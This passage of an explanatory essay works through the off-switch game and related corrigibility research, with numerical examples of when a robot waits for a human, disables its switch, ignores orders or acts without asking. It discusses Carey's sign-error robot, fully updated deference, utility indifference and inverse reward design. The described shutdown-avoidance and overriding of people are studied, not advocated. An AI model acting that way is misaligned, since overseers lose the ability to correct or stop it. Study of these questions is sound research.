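Neither can be above zero, and each equals zero only if Alice is sure to make the choice the robot would have made for her. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' equation 4 swaps these two cases. As printed, it would give a robot that is certain of its objective a positive incentive to wait for an unreliable human, the opposite of what they are proving.) Suppose the designer wrote down u = 10 and the plan is really worth −20 to Alice. She will switch the robot off for a good reason, but the robot can only interpret this as a mistake. If it expects such mistakes, it does better to disable the switch.

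### How many mistakes are too many?

Real people do make mistakes, so the robot has to compare Alice's judgment with its own. In the simplest case, the plan is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and Alice makes the wrong choice with probability e. Acting is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

If the robot waits, Alice allows a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

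10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

When p is above one half, the robot's best guess is to act. Waiting beats acting only if p − e is greater than 2p − 1, which simplifies to

e < 1 − p.

The right-hand side is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, so it should wait only for someone less likely to be wrong than it is. When p is below one half, its best guess is to switch itself off, and by the same reasoning it should wait only if e is less than p.

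| Probability that the plan is good | Act | Wait, Alice never errs | Wait, she errs 10% of the time | Wait, she errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

If Alice errs 10% of the time, the robot stops waiting for her once it is more than 90% sure that the plan is good, even though she is as reliable as before. If the robot's confidence is justified, going ahead is better for her on average.

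Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and give an example where we would clearly want it. A self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car can be very sure that it should drive safely to school, while the toddler can hardly judge whether anything is wrong. If the car is 99% sure and the toddler presses the switch at random, acting is worth 9.8 points and waiting is worth 4.9. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the passenger's judgment. But the car itself estimates that judgment, so a car that badly underestimated an adult's judgment would treat that adult like the toddler.

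Russell has sometimes stated the result without the condition that the human is rational. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he summarised it by saying that a robot has "a non-negative incentive" to let people turn it off if it is unsure what they want. The robot in the third row of the table is uncertain, but its incentive to wait for Alice is −0.5 when she errs 10% of the time.

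### When the stakes are unequal

The threshold of 1 − p applies only because a good plan gains exactly as much as a bad one loses. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's best move for other beliefs about U and other kinds of human error. They reduced the problem to five numbers: the probability p that the plan is good, the average gain G if it is, the average loss L if it isn't, and two error rates. Call the chance that Alice blocks a good plan b, and the chance that she allows a bad one m. Waiting beats acting if

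(1 − p)(1 − m)L > pbG.

The left-hand side is the expected harm she prevents, and the right-hand side is the expected benefit she blocks by mistake. For waiting to beat switching off as well, p(1 − b)G must be greater than (1 − p)mL. These formulas follow the proof of Wängberg and colleagues' main theorem, not the printed statement, which replaces one of the error rates with its complement. The printed condition for preferring to act also requires two negative terms to have a positive sum, which is impossible.

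In the kitchen example, p is 0.6, G is 30 and L is 20. If Alice blocks 20% of good plans and allows 20% of bad ones, she prevents 6.4 points of harm and blocks 3.6 points of benefit on average, so Δ is 2.8. The break-even error rate is about 31%, not the 40% that the equal-stakes rule would give, because a good plan does more good than a bad plan does harm.

A small chance of a large loss has the opposite effect. If a plan has a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 50, acting gains 0.49 points on average, while waiting for the decision of a person who errs 5% of the time gains about 0.92. The robot should wait even though it is 99% sure the plan is good and the person is right only 95% of the time.

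Whether the robot waits for Alice also depends on the type of mistake she makes. If she allows every good kitchen plan but misses half the bad ones, she still prevents 4 points of harm and blocks no benefit, so the robot waits. If she stops every bad plan but also blocks half the good ones, she prevents 8 points of harm and blocks 9 points of benefit, so the robot acts without her. When the robot's best guess is to act, an overly permissive human never gives it a reason to bypass her but an overly cautious one may, which is a problem for anyone who wants a cautious person in charge of the switch.

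Wängberg and colleagues replaced the fallible human with a rational one whose preferences are random, so that they could use the ordinary tools of game theory. With some probability she wants what is good for her, and otherwise she wants the exact opposite. Benavoli and colleagues object that it is counterintuitive to model a fallible person as trying to minimise her own utility, and that the robot in this version learns nothing about her preferences. The substitution seems harmless for calculating the payoffs, because the human has only two choices and a mistake always means choosing the worse one. With three or more choices, she could choose wrongly without choosing the worst option.

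Wängberg and colleagues' five numbers are sufficient only if Alice is as likely to block a very good plan as a slightly good one, and as likely to allow a very bad plan as a slightly bad one. The paper claims more, that they are sufficient for arbitrary beliefs and forms of irrationality. Suppose that she still gets 20% of good plans and 20% of bad ones wrong, but only those closest to zero. She then blocks good plans worth up to 12 points and allows bad ones that lose up to 8. The five numbers are the same as before, but waiting is now worth 16.96 points instead of 12.8. The formula still works if each error rate is weighted by how much the plans would gain or lose, but then the robot needs to know more about Alice than how often she is wrong.

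### The Gaussian result

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model of error does depend on the stakes. Their noisily rational human follows the same rule as the cat that sometimes erred, with β equal to 1/α, so she makes no mistakes when β is 0. She lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

If β is 10, she allows a plan worth 10 points 73% of the time and one worth 40 points 98% of the time.

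They also assume that the robot's belief about U is Gaussian, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This makes it possible to write the covariance in a more informative way. If f is the bell curve, its slope is f′(u) = −(u − μ)f(u)/σ². So

Cov(π, U) = ∫ π(u)(u − μ)f(u) du

= −σ² ∫ π(u)f′(u) du

= σ² ∫ π′(u)f(u) du = σ²E[π′].

The third line uses integration by parts, and π′ is the rate at which Alice's chance of approving rises as the plan gets better. The value of waiting is therefore μE[π] + σ²E[π′].

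If μ is positive, we subtract μ, the value of acting:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]).

If μ is negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off for 0 points, so nothing needs subtracting:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π].

Let C be the event that Alice overrides the robot's best guess. When μ is positive, that means switching the robot off, which has probability 1 − E[π]. When μ is negative, it means letting the robot go ahead, which has probability E[π]. Both cases then become

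Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

*The Off-Switch Game* gets the same final formula, but its proof sketch assigns the two cases to the wrong signs of μ. The slip remains in the conference version, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues published in 2017.

The first term is what the robot gains because Alice's decisions depend on U. It combines the robot's uncertainty, σ², with how strongly she responds to the value of the plan, averaged over the values the robot thinks possible. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overrode it just as often but at random. It grows with the strength of the robot's opinion, |μ|, and with how often she overrides the robot.

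Here are four cases in which the robot expects the plan to be worth 10 points.

| Robot's uncertainty σ | Alice's noise β | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 7.04 | 3.09 | 3.96 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.62 | 3.52 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.48 | 2.79 | −2.31 |

Alice's decisions are equally noisy in the second and fourth rows, but only the robot in the second row, which is less certain, waits for her. The fourth row is a milder version of the toddler's case, with a confident machine and an unreliable human.

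Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe E[π′] loosely as a measure of the human's rationality, and the last two rows show that the measure is inexact. The first term is larger for the noisy Alice than for the perfectly rational one. A rational Alice changes her decision only when U crosses zero, and the robot with σ = 5 thinks U is unlikely to be near zero. The noisy Alice responds a little to differences between plans that are all worth having, which raises the covariance. But she also blocks far more of those plans, so the robot still does worse by waiting for her.

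When μ is zero, the second term disappears. The robot then expects acting and switching itself off to be equally good, so it should defer to anyone whose decisions are even slightly better than random.

### The price of too much uncertainty

If a more uncertain robot is more willing to wait, it might seem sensible to make robots very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer who sells robots to customers with different preferences. The designer knows how preferences vary across customers, and each robot gets a noisy indication of what its own customer wants. The designer could program the robot to treat that indication as less reliable than it is, which would keep the robot unsure of what its customer wants and give it a stronger incentive to wait.

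In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty further strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced. For example, in the version with gains and losses of 10 points, suppose a plan really has a 95% chance of being good and Alice errs 10% of the time. A well-calibrated robot acts and averages 9 points, while a robot programmed to believe the chance is only 80% waits for her and averages 8.5.

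Too little uncertainty also leads to worse results. If the chance is 80% but the robot believes it is 95%, it acts and averages 6 points, when waiting would have averaged 7. Benavoli and colleagues tested an extreme version of this mistake in 1,000 simulations. Each robot saw 30 noisy comparisons between options and then had to act, do nothing or defer to a fallible human. Robots that kept only their single best estimate of the human's utility, as many neural networks do, never deferred. Three methods that kept a probability distribution led to broadly similar decisions, though some only approximated it roughly. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a rough representation of uncertainty is much better than none. They count any failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is a little too strict when the robot does nothing.

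Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. Suppose it can make ten different breakfasts, one of which is worth 10 points to Alice while the others are worth −10. She drops a hint that is right nine times in ten. A robot that follows the hint and waits for her approval averages 9 points if she is rational. One that is too unsure to use the hint picks a breakfast at random and averages only 1 point, because she rejects nine suggestions out of ten and a rejected suggestion scores zero.

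In the basic game, Alice's decision is the robot's only source of further information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, use that source and then decide whether to go ahead. In the kitchen example, a robot that could discover U for itself would average 18 points, compared with only 12.8 if it waited for an Alice who makes mistakes 20% of the time, whatever the stakes.

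## When uncertainty about the objective fails to produce deference

Uncertainty about the objective leads to deference only in combination with other assumptions. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. The machine aims at the human's good.
2. It is really uncertain what that is, and its uncertainty is well calibrated, so that about 90% of the things it thinks 90% likely are true.
3. The human's choice carries information that the machine lacks.
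4. Waiting for that choice is the best way to get the information.
5. Therefore the machine waits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built all four premises into the basic off-switch game. Critics have since questioned each premise and the step to the conclusion, which relies on a particular theory of rational choice.

### Giving the machine its aim

The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) printed an exchange between Russell, whose centre at Berkeley is CHAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make a system trained by deep learning pursue a chosen goal in the outside world. In his example, engineers can train a system to steer what a webcam shows, but they can't direct it to the actual paperclips in front of it. "What Alice wants", he said, is much harder to specify than a paperclip.

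Russell replied that this is a point about deep learning, not about AI in general. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, uses an old-fashioned search through possible moves. Yudkowsky accepted that trained systems can appear to pursue simple goals in an environment that their programmers have fully defined. Programmers can fully define a Go board but not a kitchen, so for a household robot the first premise is still an unsolved engineering problem. The other objections apply even if somebody solves it.

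### A mistake that evidence cannot correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a game in which the robot tries to do what is good for the human, starts out uncertain and learns from her, but ignores the off switch because of a programming error. In a household version, the robot would choose between cleaning the kitchen with soap, worth 1 point, and using a strong cleaning product, worth 2 points if Alice isn't allergic to it and −50 if she is. The robot correctly considers the two possibilities equally likely. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so if Alice is allergic, the robot values the strong product at 2 + 52 = 54 points instead of 2 − 52 = −50.

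A faulty robot prefers the strong product whether or not Alice is allergic. If she tells it that she is allergic, it believes her and prefers the strong product even more. The 5% of cases in which she is allergic and has a faulty robot lower her average by 2.5 points. At best, she gets 2 points in the 50% of cases without an allergy, 1 point in the 45% with an allergy and a working robot, and −50 points in the remaining 5%, for an average of −1.05.

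Suppose Alice has an off switch that she can press before the robot opens the bottle. If the robot decides for itself whether to obey, the switch changes nothing, because the robot values stopping at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54. If its programmers have hard-coded it to stop when told, and it can't avoid the switch, Alice can average 1.45.

The faulty robot's uncertainty about the allergy is perfectly calibrated, and it learns the truth from her, but it is wrong about how much that fact matters and was never uncertain about this. The theorems about deference assume that the robot ends up with correct beliefs about the reward. Carey points out that meeting this condition would require a machine uncertain about everything that might matter. Nobody can compute with a prior that broad, so designers will have to use approximations, which may also contain errors.

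People want an off switch precisely for occasions when somebody has programmed the robot badly, so it is not enough to reply that any safety method fails if it is programmed badly. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the prior, the reward function or the robot's list of actions is wrong.

Russell replied in the 2022 exchange that a machine could become certain of a terrible objective only if its prior gave the true one a probability of zero. If the prior instead gives the true objective a chance of one in a million, and each observation is ten times as likely under it as under the objective the machine initially rates most probable, the two are about equally probable after six observations. After nine, the true objective is about a thousand times more probable. But under Bayes' rule, no amount of evidence can raise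 a probability of zero, which is what the true objective had in the case of the sign error.

Russell added that if the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that gives people 99.9% as much utility, they would still do far better than they would on their own. This is correct, but it measures how close an objective is to the true one by its results. An objective can match people's preferences in every respect but one and still have terrible results because, as Russell warned in 2014, an optimiser often pushes variables left out of its objective to extreme values.

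### What obedience costs

Suppose the model is right but the human is often wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, studies a robot that receives an order in every round and either follows it or does something else. The paper compares a blindly obedient robot with one that infers the person's preferences from all her orders so far and acts on its estimate.

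"Should Robots be Obedient?" compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the human's preferences from her orders and acts on them. It proves that the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, provided that its model of the human is correct. This robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. With enough experience, it obeys only the orders that best serve her preferences.

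Suppose Alice's favourite drink is worth 10 points and the alternative nothing, and she orders her favourite nine times in ten. An obedient robot averages 9 points. A robot that always serves what it believes is her favourite averages 10 if it is right, ignoring one order in ten, and 0 if it is wrong, ignoring nine in ten. Compared with obeying, it gains 1 point on average or loses 9, so it needs to be more than 90% sure that it knows her favourite. If Alice makes more mistakes, a robot that knows her favourite can improve more on obedience, but it takes longer to learn what her favourite is.

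A robot may misunderstand a person because its model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose it rates a cup of coffee by multiplying the cup's size by some weight. If the weight is positive, a large coffee is best, and if it is negative, a small one is. No weight makes a medium coffee the single best choice, so the robot will never choose one over the others, however often she asks. Milli and colleagues use a similar example to show that a robot that acts on inferred preferences can't follow an order that no preference in its model would explain.

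"Should Robots Be Obedient?" simulated robots choosing among ten possible actions. Robots whose models of human preferences left out relevant features disobeyed too much and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the blindly obedient one. This supports Russell's case for a broad prior, because including too many possibilities does much less harm than including too few.

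A robot's deference also depends on how it infers a person's preferences. The theoretically best robot combines its prior with the evidence. A simpler one ignores the prior and picks whichever preferences would make her orders most probable. Milli and colleagues proved that the simpler robot defers to her more at first, following her first order whenever some preference in its model would make that order the best one. It also acts the same whatever level of noise it assumes in her choices. If it assumes twice as much noise, it doubles all its estimates of how much she cares, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A mistaken noise level can change what the theoretically best robot does.

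The simpler robot can use its early obedience to test its model. It obeys ten orders unconditionally, then checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first order it received. If it would not have followed nearly all of them, its model is probably missing something, and it obeys from then on. In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run.

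Carey found a case that the check can't catch. Suppose a robot can't tell decaffeinated coffee from regular and always makes regular. Alice orders decaf every morning, but the robot registers each order as "coffee". Its model predicted that order, so the robot passes the check and keeps serving her regular coffee. A robot that confused "stop" with "carry on" in the same way would also pass the check, and it would never stop when told to.

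Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience, because a robot's model of people will almost certainly be wrong somewhere.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

The more a robot learns about Alice, the fewer mistakes she can make before it stops deferring to her. When gains and losses are equal, the robot defers only if her error rate is below its chance of being wrong. In other cases, the limit on her error rate falls much faster as the robot becomes more certain.

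| Range of U | Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 60% | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 99% | 0.01% |
| −0.1 to 99.9 | 99.9% | 0.0001% |

If q is the robot's probability that the plan is bad, the limit in these examples is q²/(q² + (1 − q)²). The probability is squared because a more confident robot here expects a bad plan to be both less likely and less harmful. Neth (2025) calculated the second row in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, using the example of an assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Neth noted that any error rate above zero will stop a sufficiently confident assistant from asking.

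At an error rate of 2%, that assistant values booking without asking at 40 points and waiting for her decision at 39.68. If it could hear her answer and then choose for itself, it would book the hotel even after a "no", because the "no" lowers its estimate of the booking's value only from 40 points to about 2.8. Neth uses this to distinguish deferring from learning. By the theorem that free information never hurts, a robot that hears Alice's answer and then chooses for itself loses nothing by listening. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that defers, because deferring means giving up the option of ignoring her.

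Yudkowsky calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. The 2022 exchange illustrated it with a machine that is uncertain whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose these are equally likely, the right product is worth 100 points and the others are worth nothing. If people switch the machine off, they will make the right product themselves, but less efficiently, so the result is worth 60 points.

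| What the machine does | Value by its own estimate |
|---|---|
| Makes its best guess now | 33 |
| Lets people switch it off | 60 |
| Stays on, learns which they want, then makes it | Nearly 100 |

The off-switch game includes only the first two options, and deferring is the machine's better choice. Once the third option is available, the machine does better by not deferring. Even while it is still uncertain, it has a reason not to let anyone switch it off if it expects to learn what it needs.

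If people do want one of the three products, they get 100 points instead of 60, so it is hard to see what they have lost. A defender of assistance games can therefore say that deference *should* lapse once a machine knows what we want, just as the car should ignore the toddler. But if people want none of the three, the machine will still collect all the evidence it can, settle on paperclips or staples, and be as confident as if it were right. The defender's reply works only when the machine's confidence is justified, and we want an off switch mainly for cases where it isn't. Neth similarly argues that the game was meant to spare designers from writing down the right reward function, but if deference depends on the robot's prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard.

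Russell objected that staying on to observe is also an action, which the machine could propose and let people decide on, like any other plan. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it. If it might cause harm, for example by using scarce resources, the machine has the usual reason to wait for their decision. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, not when it becomes certain, and that it can foresee this point and protect itself beforehand.

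A machine can run out of useful evidence without having found the truth. Some of the ambiguity in inferring rewards remains however much behaviour an observer sees, and a machine that expects no further evidence acts on the average of the possibilities left. Russell's reply also relies on the machine treating a press of the switch as informed. If people press it because they want none of the three products, the machine has no hypothesis that matches their reason, so it can only count the press as a mistake or as evidence for one of the wrong products.

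*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* identifies the central question as whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that cannot be corrected. Yudkowsky thinks that every learning rule anyone can currently state would lead to this, with disastrous results, though this is a prediction about future priors and he offers no proof. He concedes that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, and that Russell's approach therefore makes progress towards a machine nobody would need to switch off, but he denies that it makes progress towards one that would let people switch it off.

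### A rational human who can't see everything

In the basic game, the human, Alice, knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), also co-authored by Russell, dropped this assumption. It kept Alice perfectly rational and gave the robot no penalty for asking her, yet found that the robot should sometimes act without asking.

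In their simplest example, the human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant doesn't. The assistant has some code for the job and can see whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. She can't see this. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth nothing. Running it is worth:

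| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for the human to decide. With version 1.0, running unknown code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. With version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. Her average across both versions is 1 point. These are the best decisions she can make, but they are wrong whenever the code is legacy, because she stops it when it would gain 3 points and allows it when it loses 1.

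The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks her only when the code is modern. Legacy code then averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point. Modern code averages 2.5, because she lets it run on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. The overall average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well.

The assistant could fix this by telling her what kind of code it has. She can then make the right decision every time, for an average of 2 points, and the assistant can always wait. But they get the same average if she tells the assistant which version she has, and then it never needs to wait. Garber and colleagues proved that, in general, a player who knows everything relevant that the other knows can make the decision alone, even if neither knows everything about the world. The original theorem is the case where that player is the human.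 A machine with more sensors and faster computation may well be better informed than the human, except about the human's preferences.

Partly closing the information gap between the human and the assistant can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always wait if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, and the pair averages 1 point. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run one of the two types of code without asking, which raises the average to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited. Garber and colleagues also constructed games in which letting the assistant send one more message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Nobody knows how common such games are outside the paper.

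Although the human's average score goes up each time, Garber and colleagues see reason to worry because the score may leave out some of what she cares about. In the file example, she might mind a crashed computer far more than −5 suggests, or simply want the final say over her own files. The assistant's case for acting alone depends on the numbers in the table reflecting these preferences.

### Machines that follow other rules of choice

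Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also depends on an assumption about how the machine makes decisions. The theorem about free information applies to a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that real machines may meet neither condition.

A designer might want a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. One theory of this kind starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by, say, the square of its probability. Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise loses 10, and Alice errs 10% of the time. To an expected-utility maximiser, waiting for her is worth 2 points, so it waits. The cautious robot sees a 93% chance of avoiding the loss and a 27% chance of the gain, and values waiting at

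−10 + 0.93² × 10 + 0.27² × 10 = −0.62.

It therefore switches itself off without asking.

This robot at least errs toward waiting, which is safer. If the plan has a 90% chance of success, an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between acting and waiting, at 8 points each, while the cautious robot values acting at 6.20 and waiting at 6.36. If Alice never errs, no theory of risk is needed, because waiting for her decision is at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever U turns out to be. The objection applies only when her answer might mislead the robot, or when the robot chooses for itself after hearing it.

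The possibility of updating wrongly can also keep a machine from deferring. A person who knows that they overreact to headlines might sensibly avoid the news before deciding whether to sell their shares. Neth has shown that a machine that gives any probability to updating wrongly will, in some situations, do better by its own estimate if it refuses free information. A machine would have good reason to allow for such errors, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction. As with caution about risk, the problem doesn't arise if a rational Alice's decision takes effect automatically, since the robot then doesn't need to update.

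Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, examine the human's rationality rather than the robot's. A person may have incomplete preferences, as a visitor who has never tasted tea or coffee may be unable to rank them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look imperfectly rational to the robot, because she may choose differently when it asks again.

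Suppose Alice can't compare using her spare room as a study with using it as a guest room. The robot makes her choose ten times, and she says "study" five times. If it assumes that she has complete preferences, it will conclude either that she values the two uses almost equally or that her answers are unreliable. The second conclusion could make it less willing to wait for her on other matters, where she knows what she wants. The remedy is to let her say that she can't compare the two uses. Companies that train language models on people's choices between two answers usually don't offer that option.

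### Making the machine indifferent to its switch

These difficulties suggest looking for a machine that accepts shutdown without having to learn anything from it. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out what such a machine should do in *Corrigibility*, a paper named after their term for a machine that lets people correct it. In Carey's summary, the machine should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, but no incentive to prevent the press or to press the button itself. It should have an incentive to create other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.

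The main proposal for achieving this is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong had described in 2010. Whenever Alice switches the robot off, its reward function gives it the reward it would have expected if left on. If it expects 10 points from reorganising the kitchen, it gets 10 points either way and has nothing to gain by resisting. Even the robot with the sign error would stop, because the error would inflate the reward for being switched off as much as the reward it expected from continuing. Indifference therefore doesn't require a calibrated prior or a competent human, which is a great advantage over the off-switch game.

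The drawback of hard-coding a robot to stop when told is that it has no incentive to keep its off switch working. Carey tested several such designs on the sign-error game, checking in each case whether the human has any policy that scores above zero on average. These robots all stop when told, but they can avoid situations in which somebody could tell them to stop.

| Reward for shutting down | Can the human score above zero? |
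|---|---|
| None | No: a faulty robot avoids the switch |
| A large fixed reward | No: every robot shuts itself down, including those that work |
| Indifference, if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little | Yes |
| Indifference, if avoiding the switch gains the robot a little | No |

The circumstances in the last two rows differ only slightly, so Carey calls the method brittle. Making the robot exactly indifferent in every situation doesn't solve the problem, because then nothing determines what it does. If it broke ties by deferring to Alice, it would defer to her on everything and no longer be autonomous.

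Three theorems in Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggest the trouble goes beyond one method. They show that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. As Benavoli and colleagues explain the result, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring that about, and an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

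Their own solution uses the "non-Archimedean utilities" of their title. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains outweigh any loss. If a robot loses 1,000 points for ignoring a shutdown instruction, a task worth 1,001 justifies ignoring it. Benavoli and colleagues instead rank the robot's options lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. The robot first checks which options comply with the current instruction about the switch, then compares only those by how well they serve the task. Its preference has to depend on the instruction, because if being off added or subtracted a fixed number of points, the robot would favour being off, or being on, regardless of what Alice had said.

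This meets the conditions in theory, though Benavoli and colleagues say that a robot would have difficulty learning such a preference from data about people's choices. Absolute priority also has a familiar drawback when outcomes are uncertain. If a robot could reduce its chance of mishearing a shutdown instruction from one in a billion to one in two billion, it would take that precaution before making any coffee, and it might never run out of such precautions. It would defer because of a rule its designers had fixed in advance, and its uncertainty about the objective would affect only its other work.

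### Theorems and engineering

Given what each player knows, how often the human errs and what else the machine could do, one can calculate whether the human's choice is informative enough and whether waiting is the machine's best option. If both conditions hold, a machine that maximises expected utility will provably defer. But these calculations use the machine's own estimates of what it knows and how reliable the human is, so any error in those estimates affects its decision to wait.

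Theorems of this kind cannot establish the machine's aim or its calibration, because they assume both. Both depend on how engineers design and train the machine. Neth describes the resulting dilemma for anyone who wants provable safety. Strong assumptions give interesting guarantees that may not apply to the machines people build, while weak assumptions apply to more machines but prove little about them. Engineers can measure calibration where they can check the answers, such as whether visitors wanted the drinks that the robot predicted. They have no such record for decisions like whether to carry out a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange, an example of Russell's that Neth discusses.

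## How far working systems keep uncertainty about their objective

Calibration matters only if a machine is still uncertain about its objective when it acts. The questions to ask about any working method are therefore whether the machine has a distribution over objectives while it acts and whether it would behave differently without one.

### A reward function as evidence

Suppose Alice, an engineer, builds a robot to cross open country to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward function favours getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. Then the robot comes to a strip of lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her function has no penalty for it, and a robot that optimises the function exactly as written drives into the lava.

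Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, used this example to argue that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assumed that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the worlds they have in mind. If Alice really wants r, the probability that she writes r̃ is proportional to

exp(α × the average r that a robot earns by following r̃ in the training world),

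where α measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over what she might want. The exact calculation is usually too slow, but there is a short cut. The robot works out how it would behave in the training world under r̃, pretends that Alice demonstrated that behaviour α times, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on the demonstrations.

The training world had no lava, so reward functions that penalise lava, ignore it or favour it would all have produced the same behaviour there. The robot's belief about the value of lava therefore stays as broad as its prior.

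That belief may not change what the robot does. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. The short route takes four steps and crosses the lava, and the detour takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible values for crossing the lava.

| Value of crossing lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −14 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 20 | 26 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 |
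| Worst case | −14 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the short route, just like the robot that took Alice's function literally. This is the mean-reward argument again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in their appendix that averaging would discard the uncertainty they had worked hard to obtain, so they made the robot plan for the worst case instead, and it takes the detour.

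Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because rewards are only relative. If staying put scores zero under every candidate reward, the robot will move only when moving scores above zero under all of them. The choice of reference point therefore determines what the robot does when the candidates disagree. In preliminary tests, the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best as the reference point.

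Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps that were 5% lava, after a simulated designer had chosen a reward for maps with none. The cautious robot usually avoided the lava, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw sensor readings. When lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, the robot coped by heading for a target that both sensors recognised. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The robot that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as the target. The cautious robot did worse because it faced a harder inference, in which it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels and also estimate how uncertain that explanation was.

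The experiments used only rewards that were weighted sums of features, and the method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. The caution is also indiscriminate, so the robot would go round the strange red strip even if it were worth 20 points to Alice. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) kept both the distribution over rewards and the risk-averse planning, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had expected the greater benefit to come from asking the designer. In the example, a robot that could ask about lava for 1 point would average 10.3 points, and it would no longer need to be risk-averse to make use of its uncertainty.

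### One reward model for everybody

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, became a standard way to turn language models into chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices. In the usual version, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

which is the rule that the noisily rational Alice followed at the off switch, with β equal to 1. Further training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores.

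The uncertainty disappears when the designer fits the reward model. If 60% of people choose A over B, the model scores A about 0.41 points higher, whether everyone is nearly indifferent or 60% strongly want A and 40% strongly want B. In the second case, asking which group the user belongs to would be well worth it, but the scores don't distinguish that case from the first.

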